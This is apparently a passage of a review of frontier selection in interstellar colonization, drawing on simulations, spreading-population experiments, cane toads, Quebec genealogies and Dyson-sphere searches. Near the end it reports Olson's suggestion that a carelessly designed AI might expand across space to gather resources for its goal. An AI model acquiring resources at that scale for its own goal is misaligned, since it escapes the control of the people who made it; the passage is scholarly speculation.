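*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) simulates rival civilizations in a galaxy of 200 planets. When two started at about the same time, each took roughly half the galaxy. When one started earlier, it either wiped out the other or left it a few planets. Only a civilization with no limit on how many colonies each planet can send out could hold the whole galaxy indefinitely. That limit was an input to the model, so the simulation does not show how selection would change it.

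| Simulation | Size | How colonies or probes differ | What they inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley, after Landis | Grid, six neighbours per site | Colonizer or stay-at-home | Nothing: each new colony's type is random |
| Starling and Forgan | Billions of stars and planets | A fixed number from −1 to +1 | No second generation |
| Forgan | 500 stars | Predator or prey | Their type, without mutation |
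| Chen and colleagues | No map | Original or mutant | Their type, but originals can mutate |
| Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues | 10,000 systems | No differences | Everything |
| Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer | 200 planets | Growth rates vary by up to 10 per cent | Technology, but not growth rates |

No simulation from 2025 or 2026 seems to include probes that pass their strategies to their copies with variation. *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (Scharf, 2026) simulates life spreading through a single planetary system, but treats that life as a monoculture and leaves competition and evolution for later work. Ecologists commonly simulate inherited variation. *Agent-based Monte Carlo simulations for reaction-diffusion models, population dynamics, and epidemic spreading* (2025) describes a model in which each predator has a number for its hunting skill, each prey animal has one for its skill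 at escaping, and offspring inherit these numbers with some variation. A similar program for probes would need a map and, for each probe, numbers for how long it stays and how fast it flies.

### What a simulation could add to the equations

Existing simulations are too short to show how long selection takes, which would be the most useful result. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues ran their fronts for about 100 launch periods. After 100 generations, a lineage that leaves 1 per cent fewer daughters per generation than its rival still has 37 per cent as many colonies, so a run of that length would show only the beginning of selection. A simulation that showed how long selection takes would also have to be larger. In the worked example a flight covers 82 light-years, and a cube ten flights wide contains about 1.3 million stars at the density found near the Sun.

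A simulation could also include luck, which the equations average out. Repeated runs would show how often a better lineage dies out while still rare, and how long a slow lineage can hold a region because no faster one has arisen nearby. The programmer could let some colonists stay behind at each oasis and see whether their descendants keep frontier habits or become more patient.

A program could also compare colonists who work out their best move, as Hanson assumes, with colonists who only copy their parents. The copiers' results would depend heavily on the size of their copying errors. Settlements copy perfectly in Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' model, while colonies in Landis's don't copy at all. Hanson's race needs copying that falls between these extremes, and a simulation could find how wide that range is.

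## Laboratory experiments on spreading populations

Organisms inherit their parents' traits with small errors, so a population spreading along a row of dishes has the inherited variation that most simulations of probes lack. Biologists can also turn off selection at the frontier by mixing up the individuals after each generation or replacing them with fresh stock. The population still grows and spreads, but the best spreaders no longer build up at the edge. Comparing how far these populations and undisturbed ones spread shows how much distance evolution adds.

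### How fast a living front moves

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published the standard equation for a spreading population in 1937, and the mathematicians Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov analysed it in the same year. Individuals wander at random and reproduce until the ground is full. If u is the number of individuals per unit of length at place x and time t, then

∂u/∂t = D × ∂²u/∂x² + r × u × (1 − u/K)

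Here D measures how quickly individuals wander, r is the population's growth rate when uncrowded, and K is the density at which the population stops growing.

At the far edge there are so few individuals that the bracket is almost exactly 1. Suppose the density there falls off as e^(−a(x − ct)), where c is the speed of the front and a is the steepness of the slope. Substituting this into the equation gives

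c = Da + r/a

The smallest possible c occurs at a = √(r/D), and a population that starts from a limited patch settles down to that speed:

c = 2√(rD)

This is the Fisher wave. Doubling either the growth rate or the diffusion coefficient makes it 41 per cent faster. The speed doesn't depend on the carrying capacity K, so crowding behind the edge doesn't affect the speed.

Growth rate affects the speed of a probe frontier less than that of a Fisher wave, because probes spend most of each generation in flight at a fixed speed. Reducing the growth rate by 1 per cent slows a Fisher wave by 0.5 per cent, but it slowed the frontier by only about 0.3 per cent in the worked example of Hanson's model.

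The formula treats r and D as fixed, but both can evolve, and D can rise at the edge through a process biologists call spatial sorting. If beetles are released at one end of a corridor, the ones farthest along a few hours later will mostly be good walkers. They mate with their neighbours, which are also good walkers, and if walking ability is inherited, their young will walk well too. Unlike natural selection, spatial sorting works even if good walkers have no more young than other beetles. In practice the two usually act together, because beetles at a thinly settled edge have more food each.

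The process would be simpler for probes because they would not mate. A fast probe's copies can inherit all its traits, without a slower partner diluting them.

### Shuffled beetles

Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread along rows of Petri dishes. Each dish held seven black-eyed peas, and a short tube led to the next. They put 50 beetles at one end of each row. In each of ten generations, they opened the tubes for two hours, then closed them and gave the beetles 30 days to breed. In nine rows, the beetles bred wherever they had walked. In nine others, Ochocki and Miller mixed all the beetles together and redistributed them at random, keeping the number of males and females in each dish unchanged.

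The undisturbed beetles spread 8.9 per cent farther on average than the shuffled ones. Their speed was also much less predictable. The variance between rows was 41 times as large as in the shuffled rows, so a typical row differed from the average by more than six times as much. The two slowest rows were both undisturbed. When Ochocki and Miller reared descendants of the leading beetles under identical conditions, those from undisturbed rows moved farther but did not have more offspring.

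Evolution probably slowed the spread in some rows because so few beetles founded each new dish. Often only one or two reached the leading dish, and even if they were poor walkers, their descendants had a head start. Biologists call this gene surfing because a gene can ride the front of the wave just by being there early.

Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, ran nearly the same experiment with flour beetles in 60 rows of small boxes. After eight generations the undisturbed populations were spreading 6 per cent faster than the shuffled ones (margin of error 1.3 to 11.6 per cent), and the variance in distance had almost doubled. Descendants of edge beetles dispersed about 35 per cent more than descendants of shuffled ones, though that figure is very uncertain. The edge descendants' growth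 rate was 9.9 per cent lower.

Entering these figures into the Fisher formula as changes in D and r gives a front about 10 per cent faster. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues calculated a maximum gain of 13 per cent. They expected the real gain to be smaller, because beetles just behind the edge also contribute to the spread and the differences took several generations to develop.

The lower growth rate fits poorly with Hanson's picture, in which the frontier favours lineages that are good at both moving and reproducing. It doesn't seem to be a trade-off for better walking, since the two traits were almost uncorrelated. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues suspect that harmful genes became common at the edge by chance. According to Ochocki and Miller, other studies of spreading populations have found fecundity reduced or unchanged, although at least one found a faster life cycle. The beetle experiments therefore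 support selection for speed of movement much better than selection for putting all resources into reproduction.

The beetle experiments also bear on Hal Finney's objection that selection at the frontier cannot shape the behaviour of those who fall behind. Dispersal at the edge was 92 per cent higher than in the crowded core, where the beetles moved even less than the shuffled ones. Good walkers kept leaving the core, so within eight generations it was filled with beetles that tended to stay put. Colonists at an oasis could likewise become less inclined to move as their restless neighbours kept leaving.

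### Plants that have to cross gaps

The beetles' dishes were evenly spaced and easy to reach. In *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016) grew thale cress, a small weed, in landscapes more like oases in a desert. They set out lines of pots, either touching or separated by gaps of 4, 8 or 12 times the average distance a seed travels. They sowed equal shares of 14 genetic types in the first pot of each line. The plants almost always self-pollinate, so each type behaves like a clone.

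Simulated rain scattered the seeds, and the plants spread for six generations. In one treatment, each generation grew from the seeds that had landed. In the other, Williams and colleagues replaced every seedling with a random one from the original mixture, which kept the number of plants at each place the same but prevented the mix of types from changing.

With no gaps, the evolving populations spread 11 per cent farther than the non-evolving ones, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. With the widest gaps, they spread three times as far. Widening the gaps from 4 to 12 seed-distances slowed the non-evolving populations but not the evolving ones.

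| Experiment | Organism | Generations | Gain from evolution | Differences between repeats, compared with the non-evolving populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochocki and Miller | Bean beetles | 10 | 8.9% farther | Variance 41 times as large |
| Weiss-Lehman and colleagues | Flour beetles | 8 | 6% faster | Variance almost doubled |
| Williams and colleagues, no gaps | Thale cress | 6 | 11% farther | Smaller |
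| Williams and colleagues, widest gaps | Thale cress | 6 | 200% farther | Smaller |

The amount of genetic change was about the same at every gap size, so faster evolution doesn't explain the larger effect. Taller plants, which tend to throw their seeds farther, did better where the gaps were wide. The types that competed best in crowded pots became more common at every gap size, but this probably helped the spread most in the gapped landscapes. Few seeds cross a wide gap, so a pot usually has to fill up before it produces enough seeds for one to get across. Crowding therefore affects the speed of the front when there are wide gaps, though it has no influence on a Fisher wave. The same applies to Hanson's colonies, which must also build up a stock before launching.

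The threefold gain is the strongest laboratory evidence that frontier selection could matter in interstellar colonization, but it comes from sorting a mixture that already contained good and bad spreaders. Williams and colleagues point out that it can't be used to estimate how fast new mutations would produce better ones. The gain over six generations also can't be extrapolated to the roughly 1,220 generations needed to cross the Galaxy in the worked example, because a mixture has no variation left to sort once the best type has taken over.

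Evolution made the plants' speed more predictable but the beetles' less so. Ochocki and Miller suggest that sex explains the difference. Among the plants, which are clones, the fastest type takes the front every time, whereas sexual reproduction reshuffles the beetles' genes each generation. On this reasoning, rival fleets of self-copying probes would behave more like the plants. Sex can't fully explain the difference, though, because luck also affects which clones lead. In the lines without gaps, the leading types varied more from one line to the next than chance alone would predict, apparently because whichever type got ahead first tended to stay ahead.

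### A best speed for each distance

All these experiments measured success at the very front. Liu, Cremer and colleagues (2019), in *An evolutionary stable strategy to colonize spatially extended habitats*, asked which bacteria succeed at a given distance from the start, long after the front has passed. They put swimming *E. coli* at the centre of a dish of soft agar and waited 24 hours until bacteria filled the dish. Then they took a small sample at a fixed distance from the centre, moved it to the centre of a fresh dish, and started again. They ran five series, sampling at 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 millimetres, for 50 rounds, or about 600 generations.

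Bacteria from the outer positions became faster and faster, while those from the inner positions became slower. Those from 15 millimetres stayed near the original speed of about 6 millimetres an hour. Growth rates hardly changed, so the slow strains had not gained faster growth by losing speed.

When Liu and colleagues mixed a fast strain and a slow one in equal amounts, the slow strain took the inner part of the dish and the fast strain took the outer part. With three strains they got three zones, from the slowest at the centre to the fastest outside. If each strain grew alone, the faster one was more abundant everywhere, so the slow strain's advantage near the centre appeared only when the two competed. From these results and a mathematical model, Liu and colleagues derived a rule for the speed u that no mutant can beat at a distance X, when the bacteria grow at rate λ:

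u ∝ λ × X

The best speed for winning territory at distance X doubles when X doubles. A strain that spreads faster than this reaches X earlier but loses the territory there to rivals that settled more individuals in it.

This resembles Hanson's later argument that settlers left behind, rather than the racers, determine who lives in a region in the long run. In the bacterial version, pioneers at the front leave offspring behind as they advance, and these grow and fill the territory. The reachable universe is also a finite habitat, so the rule suggests that patient lineages might end up holding the space near home and hasty ones the space far away. The hasty ones would still hold most of the territory, because most of a sphere's volume is in its outer part.

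But this mechanism may not apply to interstellar probes. The bacteria move by following food signals, which they use up as they go, and Liu and colleagues attribute the best speed to interactions among the pioneers at the front. In a medium without such signals, the bacteria became faster at every distance tested. Probes that steer for stars chosen in advance might be more like the bacteria in that medium.

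### Luck at the edge

A lineage can also take over a region without being better at anything. Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, mixed two strains of *E. coli* that were identical except for the colour of a fluorescent protein, and placed a drop of about a million cells on hard agar, where the bacteria can't swim. Over four days the colony grew outward and the colours separated into single-coloured wedges. In one dish, which started with about 1,000 cells, only 5 per cent had the rarer colour, but two patches of that colour still grew into wedges that reached the rim.

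Only the cells in a band about 0.07 millimetres wide at the edge were reproducing into new ground, so chance mattered a great deal, as it does in a very small population, even though the colony had many millions of cells. A colour disappeared from the front when its two borders wandered into each other. On a round colony, colours eventually stop disappearing because the rim grows faster than the borders wander. Hallatschek and colleagues calculated that the number of surviving wedges depends on the radius of the starting drop and hardly at all on how many cells it contains. Doubling the radius should leave about 27 per cent more wedges.

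The settled cells behind the edge did not move and were not displaced, so the final pattern recorded the order in which cells arrived, and the region permanently kept the character of its frontier. By contrast, *Genetic interfaces at the frontier of expanding microbial colonies* (Bauermann and Nelson, 2025) models two types with Fisher's equation and lets both move everywhere. In that model, the border between the types inside the colony depends on how they affect each other when they meet. Whether an interstellar region stays as its first settlers left it would similarly depend on how much its colonies move and how well each resists displacement.

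*Genetic drift and selection in many-allele range expansions* describes four strains of *E. coli* that spread at different speeds in round colonies. After the colonies had expanded a certain distance, selection mattered more than chance. A simulation that treated the borders between strains as random walkers with a steady bias reproduced the results without further adjustment.

The same idea gives a rough figure for Hanson's race if luck shifts a border sideways by one flight, or 82 light-years, in a random direction each generation. A lineage that gives up 1 per cent of its resources at each launch loses about 2 light-years of ground per generation to a faster neighbour. That steady loss would take about 1,800 generations to exceed the random shifts, and by then the front would have moved about 150,000 light-years, more than the width of the Galaxy. For a lineage that gives up half its resources,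 the loss would exceed the random shifts after the front had moved about 2,300 light-years. The assumption probably overstates the effect of luck, since a long border averages over many colonies.

Korolev and colleagues show that on a round colony the border of a faster strain curves into a spiral, turning through the same angle each time the colony's radius doubles. A strain 10 per cent faster than its neighbours, starting from a single point on the rim of a 3-millimetre drop, would hold about half the rim by the time the colony filled a 9-centimetre dish.

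*E. coli* colonies in the laboratory usually spread outward much faster than a fitter mutant can displace its neighbours. In such cases, according to *Selective sweep probabilities in spatially expanding populations*, the mutant gains ground only at the colony's boundary and cannot replace the whole population.

### Harmful mutations

Harmful mutations can become common at the advancing edge by chance, just as harmless colours do. The 2026 review *Spatial structure* cites a finding that ten times as many mutations reach high frequency in a spreading population as in one that grows evenly. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, and the harm that builds up at the edge is called expansion load.

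In *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* (2020), Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues grew ten lines of *E. coli* with an unusually high mutation rate on agar for 39 days, or about 1,650 generations, and sequenced their genomes as they spread. The lines picked up about three mutations a day. By the end, colonies of all ten lines grew more slowly than at the start. The radius a colony reached in three days fell by an average of about a tenth of a millimetre for each day of the experiment.

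The decline was uneven. For the first 12 days, helpful mutations seem to have offset the harmful ones. Colonies then shrank significantly until day 21, perhaps because the easy improvements had run out. After that the average trend was unclear, although some lines kept getting worse. *E. coli* kept in well-stirred flasks becomes fitter over time, so the thin edge of the spreading colony appears to cause the decline, because selection there can't remove harmful mutations efficiently.

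These bacteria went through more generations than probes would need to cross the Galaxy in Hanson's worked example, and their fronts slowed down. In Liu and colleagues' outer series, fronts sped up over 600 generations. The experiments differ in several ways, but it probably matters a great deal that Liu and colleagues carried about seven million cells to each new dish, which gave selection plenty of variation to act on, and chose those cells by how far they had spread.

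*Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026), a review of biological invasions, describes a similar balance. A front speeds up if sorting dominates, as among Australia's cane toads, and stalls if accumulated defects cancel the gain in speed. It may collapse if the edge population becomes too small or too badly adapted.

### Changing ground, rivals and clones

Most of these experiments used uniform landscapes, but a change in conditions along the way can undo the advantage of speed. Usui and Angert (2024), in *Range expansion is both slower and more variable with rapid evolution*, let duckweed, a tiny floating plant, colonize landscapes with and without a temperature gradient. Populations crossing the gradient spread more slowly on average and their speeds varied more, although recent theory had suggested that stronger selection at the front would make the spread more predictable.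 Stars differ in type and in how much usable matter surrounds them, so a design that spreads fastest in one part of the Galaxy may do badly in another.

Competitors can help a population cope with such changes. Usui and Angert (2026), in *Competition enables rapid adaptation to a warming range edge*, found that duckweed at a warming edge adapted to the heat only if it evolved alongside other species. Competition also helped it evolve tolerance of a wider range of temperatures at the edge, but not in the cooler core. Wu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Spatial‐Scale Evolutionary Bias Sheds Light on the Latitudinal Diversity Gradient*, report that *E. coli* populations with more to gain from adapting spread faster and tended to drive out those with less to gain, while the reverse effect was minimal. Both results fit Hanson's expectation that rivalry strengthens selection, though neither experiment compared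 how populations spread over the same empty ground with and without rivals racing for it.

Individuals at the edge of a spreading population can also differ from those behind them for reasons that are not inherited. *Tracking Cell Movement in Two‐Dimensional, Fragmented Microcosms Reveals Dispersal Syndromes and Strategies*, published in February 2026, describes single-celled *Tetrahymena* moving along a narrow corridor to an empty patch. The cells that left differed in shape and movement from those that stayed, although all came from one clone and the experiment was too short for new mutations to matter much. Some cells may have adjusted to local conditions or differed from the start for non-genetic reasons. Finding fast probes that do little but spread at the frontier would therefore not be enough to conclude that selection had put them there. Identical probes might behave that way whenever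 they are at an empty edge, and their copies might stop doing so once the surrounding region filled up.

### From dishes to star systems

Two features of these experiments apply well to interstellar colonization. The first arrivals in an empty dish leave most of the descendants there, as the first probes to reach an oasis would under first-come ownership. Each advance also starts from very few founders, or from a single surviving probe in Hanson's model. Any flaw in that probe passes to all its descendants, and if the neighbouring colonies share the flaw, no better lineage is nearby to replace them.

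But probes need not mutate at random. A probe can check each copy against the original and discard any that differ, which beetles can't do, so expansion load might never build up. Error checking would also remove the variation that selection needs, unless lineages differ from the start or change their designs on purpose.

Engineers' foresight makes it harder to tell what the experiments imply for interstellar colonization. The beetles had to wait for better walkers to appear, whereas engineers can design a better probe and build it in the next generation, so rival fleets could reach the fastest strategy much sooner than the beetles could. Engineers can also test designs before the first launch. The evolving thale cress spread three times as far as the replanted populations because most of the original 14 types were poor at crossing gaps. If designers had already chosen the best type, replanting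 the original seed in every generation would not have slowed the spread.

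## Observations of animal invasions, human settlers and the night sky

Researchers can't shuffle a wild population after every generation, so they can rarely be sure what caused the changes they see at real frontiers. But real frontiers advance for decades and across thousands of kilometres, far beyond the scale of experiments in rows of dishes. One of the best documented is that of the cane toad, which was released in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles in sugar cane.

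### Toads at the front

*Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the toads' front advanced about 15 kilometres a year at first and about 60 kilometres a year some 80 years later. In Fisher's formula, a front's speed is proportional to how far an individual wanders in a generation, so if nothing else had changed, a toad at the modern front would have to travel about four times as far in a generation as the early arrivals did.

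Part of the change is inherited. Toads from the front move faster and farther than toads from long-settled areas, and so do their offspring. *The accelerating anuran* describes tests in which researchers filmed toads hopping along a raceway. The two groups hopped differently, even when they had grown up in captivity under the same conditions. Cane toads in their native range and in Hawai'i move little, according to *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, so the front toads are unusual and the difference isn't just due to the others slowing down after settling.

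*It is lonely at the front* reports that the toads' legs became shorter relative to their bodies as the invasion crossed Australia, then longer again in the populations at the very front. Long legs help a toad leap away from a predator but may be poorly suited to long, slow journeys. The front kept speeding up even as the trend in leg length reversed, so an engineer who saw only the first few generations of a probe frontier might guess wrongly what later probes would look like.

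Speed also harms some of the toads. In *Invasion, stress, and spinal arthritis in cane toads*, Brown, Shilton and colleagues (2007) found severe spinal arthritis in about 10 per cent of large adults in newly invaded areas. It was more common in toads that had long legs or moved often. This partly parallels Hanson's claim that racers sacrifice whatever slows them down, though most of the toads stayed healthy.

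Toads behind the front soon travel less. *Rapid shifts in dispersal behavior on an expanding range edge* (Lindström, Brown and colleagues, 2013) reports eight years of radio-tracking at one site in tropical Australia. The first toads to arrive would cover more than twice as much ground in a year as toads at the same site five years later. The best travellers may have left, as they did in the beetle experiments, or slower toads may have moved in from behind. Toads may also wander less once they have neighbours. Defence dominance doesn't apply to toads, which can't stop later arrivals from settling among them.

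The toads' fourfold acceleration is far larger than the 6 to 11 per cent that evolution added in most of the laboratory experiments, but evolution may not explain all of it. The front also moved into different terrain and a different climate, and people sometimes carry toads by accident. Raising toads in captivity shows that some of the difference between populations is inherited, but not how much of the extra 45 kilometres a year inherited differences explain. The invasion of northern Australia happened only once, and researchers cannot repeat it with the toads shuffled as a control.

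### Settlers in Quebec

Human settlers are useful for studying this selection because priests recorded their marriages and baptisms. *Deep human genealogies reveal a selective advantage to be on an expanding wave front* (Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues, 2011) uses Quebec's parish registers to reconstruct how settlement spread through the Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region. Its genealogy covers more than a million people between 1686 and 1960. The region's settlers came largely from a few founding families in neighbouring Charlevoix, and *Deciphering the genetic structure of the Quebec founder population using genealogies* dates the colonization of Saguenay to about 1840.

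Most of the region's present population descends from people who lived on or near the moving edge of settlement. Effective fertility, the number of children who went on to marry, was about 20 per cent higher among women on the edge than among women in the long-settled core. If a lineage stayed on the edge for five generations, that advantage would give it two and a half times as many descendants as a lineage in the core. High fertility also ran in families on the edge, but not in the core. The settlers' higher fertility on the edge fits Hanson's argument better than the results for flour beetles, whose edge populations grew more slowly.

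However, the edge of settlement was also where land was available. *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* reports that seventeenth-century settlers thrived in thinly populated country. The more numerous later immigrants brought more new family lines but contributed much less to the twentieth-century gene pool, partly because the territory was already full and many failed to settle.

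A couple with spare land can marry young and feed a large family, whatever their genes or upbringing. Their children can then take up land nearby and do the same. Parish registers would show the same pattern whether families passed on an opportunity or a disposition. The difference matters because only a disposition could persist once the empty land ran out. Sending families to the frontier at random would settle the question. Historians could instead compare siblings when one moved and the other stayed, but the one who moved may already have been different.

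### What a colonized sky should look like

Hanson wrote the 1998 paper partly to explain the night sky. Astronomers had found that material around each of 230 nearby Sun-like stars intercepted less than 1 per cent of the star's light. Huge clouds of gas and dust also remain untouched. If colonists had passed this way, it seems odd that they left so much unused.

In Hanson's model they would, because capturing most of a star's light or mining the star itself takes too long to pay off. Stragglers have no reason to send us messages, and the solar system could be one of the few oases that escape altogether. (We could hardly have evolved in a system that colonists had used up.)

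Hanson explains an empty-looking sky by colonists who leave little to see, but he offers several predictions that could fail. Resources that allow very fast growth should be missing from our neighbourhood, even where natural processes ought to have produced them. Rubbish should lie where those resources used to be, perhaps including old mines and launchers, since the colonists had no reason to tidy up. Dead probes and engine exhaust might remain between the stars. A "wall" of fresh colonization should be visible at some distance, which could be very great if the frontier passed us long ago.

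It is hard to check whether resources are missing, because nobody knows which materials would let the best possible technology grow fastest. Most probe designs use asteroids and small moons. Our own system still has plenty of these, and although it might be an exception, other systems have small bodies too. The nearby star GJ 581 has a debris disc that begins about 25 times as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. Hanson could reply that colonies would grow too slowly on cold rock so far from a dim star. That may be right, but each such reply makes the prediction harder to test.

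The busy zone at the frontier could be very thin. In the worked example, the frontier moves only about 18 light-years between a colony's landing and its launch. Even if stragglers kept a place busy for ten times as long, the zone would be less than 200 light-years deep in a galaxy 100,000 light-years across. A telescope that measures the light of the galaxy as a whole would probably miss it.

Hanson also gives a simpler explanation, that any one star system is extremely unlikely to start a wave of colonization. If so, nothing in the sky is puzzling. In the model, a region could look empty after colonists crossed it, but its emptiness isn't evidence that they did.

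### Searches for waste heat

If some colonists stay behind and fill their systems, as Hanson allowed in 2008, they could use a lot of energy and would then have to get rid of a lot of heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilization living on its star's light would have to radiate nearly all of that energy away as infrared. Astronomers call any large swarm of collectors around a star a Dyson sphere, though it need not be a solid shell.

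Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, favour this kind of search because it assumes little beyond the laws of thermodynamics. They also criticize the "monocultural fallacy" of explaining the absence of aliens by a typical habit, such as a taste for sustainability. The explanation fails unless every species has the habit. Hanson's point about one or two determined colonists applies the same argument within a single species.

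Two searches from 2026 looked for this heat in whole galaxies. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, examined 19,617 galaxies from an infrared survey of the whole sky. They calculated the most waste heat each galaxy could be producing by counting all its light in two infrared bands, plus a margin for error, as waste heat. They concluded that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies could be turning an amount of starlight equal to 21 per cent or more of the Milky Way's total into heat at about room temperature.

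That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. It is 3 divided by the number of galaxies whose maximum lies below the threshold, about 18,600. A galaxy that produced that much waste heat would have a maximum above the threshold and be left out of the count, so the method could never have detected one. About 1,000 galaxies were left out for this reason. Huang and colleagues had also removed galaxies whose colours suggested a burst of star formation or a feeding black hole, and they acknowledge that a galaxy full of Dyson spheres would have similar colours. Their data do rule out heavy use of starlight in about 95 per cent of the galaxies they kept.

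Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied only 129 galaxies, but their method could have detected Dyson spheres. For each galaxy they fitted a model of its stars, dust and central black hole to its brightness in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared. Adding Dyson spheres to the model never improved the fit. To check the method, they added artificial waste heat to copies of the data and tried to recover it. In galaxies that have stopped forming stars, they could detect Dyson spheres that captured as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. They calculate that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have Dyson spheres capturing a quarter of the starlight.

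These results count against interiors that are "lively and full" and run on starlight, at least in the galaxies the astronomers examined. They barely test Hanson's 1998 version, in which almost everyone leaves. The searches would also miss colonists who save their resources for a colder universe, since stored matter gives off no waste heat.

Searches of individual stars have produced candidates, but several have since been dropped. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala in Sweden, searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and in 2024 listed seven that gave off more infrared light than expected. All were M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. *Project Hephaistos – III* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) added three more and found that the stars themselves looked ordinary.

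Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – IV*, then used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe two of the seven. In both cases the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy almost exactly behind the star. The original team had estimated that about 1.2 stars in 100,000 would have such a galaxy close enough to confuse the survey. They applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars detected in the longer infrared bands, which gives two or three chance alignments. But some of those stars may have been detected in these bands only because a background galaxy had brightened them. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. That is an overestimate, because other checks would have rejected some of them, but Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that background galaxies explain all seven candidates.

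In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of background galaxies near two other candidates and weaker signs near five. Their archive images showed nothing obvious near one of the two stars the Webb telescope examined, so a clean archive image is poor evidence that an infrared excess is real.

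### Inferring speed from an empty sky

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) used the fact that we don't see any alien civilizations to estimate how fast they expand. Their paper, *If loud aliens explain human earliness, quiet aliens are also rare*, introduced the grabby aliens model. Grabby (or "loud") aliens expand, change how their territory looks, and prevent civilizations like ours from arising inside it. The model's three unknowns are how the chance of such aliens appearing rises with time, how common they are, and how fast they spread. Hanson and colleagues estimate the first from the history of life on Earth, the second by assuming that our date of arrival is typical, and the third from the absence of alien territory in our sky. They conclude that grabby aliens already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe.

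*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) gives a formula that shows why an empty sky points to high speed. If aliens had started near enough for their ships to have reached us, we wouldn't be here. If they had started somewhat farther away, we could see them, because their light would have arrived before their ships. If the ships fly at half the speed of light, the region from which they could have reached us is one-eighth of the region from which light could have, since volume grows as the cube of distance. We could see aliens who had started in the other seven-eighths.

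If aliens hold 45 per cent of the universe, the chance of finding no civilization in the inner region is 55 per cent, or e^(−0.6), so that region must contain 0.6 civilizations on average. The visible zone is seven times as large, so it should contain about 4.2, and the chance that we would see none is only 1.5 per cent. At 90 per cent of light speed the visible zone is much smaller than the inner region, and the chance of seeing none rises to 80 per cent.

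Olson reaches similar odds by a different method, using the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favours theories on which more observers like us exist. Under this rule, the chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed.

| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | Chance of an empty sky if aliens hold 45% of the universe | Chance of an empty sky under Olson's assumptions |
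|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Less than one in a billion | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 97% |

The apparently strong inference in the table may be worthless. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, point out that the self-indication assumption changes the probability of each expansion speed even before anyone searches the sky. Slow expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours, so the assumption divides the probability of each speed v by v³. Someone who began by thinking 10 per cent and 90 per cent of light speed equally likely should become 99.9 per cent confident in the slower one. A perfect search that found nothing would exactly cancel this shift and restore even odds. On this reasoning, the empty sky and our own existence together provide no evidence about speed. Hanson and colleagues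 conclude otherwise because they make a different assumption about how typical we are, and philosophers have not settled which kind of assumption is right. Olson calls the self-indication assumption the weakest link in the 2020 argument.

No one has done a perfect search, either. In the same example, a search that could detect one civilization in ten would leave the person 88 per cent confident in the slower speed, and one that could detect one in a hundred would leave them 98.5 per cent confident. Olson and Ord don't estimate how good existing data are. Most of the galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample lie within about 400 million light-years, while Olson thinks a visible civilization could be up to about 8 billion light-years away. The sample therefore spans roughly a ten-thousandth of the relevant volume.

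The inference also depends on alien territory looking different from wilderness. In Hanson's own 1998 model, it might not, except at a thin and possibly faint wall. In 2021, Hanson and colleagues allowed that the changes could be subtle. They wrote that expansion could then be slower, and that we should look for the edges of alien territory, which would appear as long circular arcs in the sky.

Both models also assume that all expanding civilizations spread at about the same speed. Olson argues that spacecraft become so much harder to build near light speed that all these civilizations end up close to the same practical limit. This assumes that civilizations push towards the limit, which is much of what frontier selection is supposed to explain.

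Seeing an expanding civilization would tell us its speed, but it would also mean that we could claim less space ourselves. In Olson (2017), *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If we saw a civilization starting to expand 3 billion light-years away and set out at once at the same speed, it would already have been spreading towards us for as long as its light had taken to arrive. Olson's equations imply that we would end up with about 35 per cent of the volume we could otherwise have taken if both sides flew at half the speed of light, and about 6 per cent at nine-tenths. Two such civilizations 90 degrees apart in the sky would surround us completely if ships could fly faster than about 76 per cent of light speed.

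Even if we saw a civilization expanding through space, we might not know whether frontier selection had shaped it. Olson suggests that the largest visible phenomena in the universe could be the result of accidents with artificial superintelligence, in which a carelessly designed AI expands to gather resources for its goal. From a billion light-years away, a single AI spreading at top speed would look much the same as many rival lineages racing each other.

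## Would one AI's probes come to differ from each other?

Suppose a single AI launches every probe there is and gives them all the same goals. Frontier selection could still begin among them, but only if some probes became more inclined to hurry than others and passed that inclination on to their copies. Breeders of plants and animals have a formula for this, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

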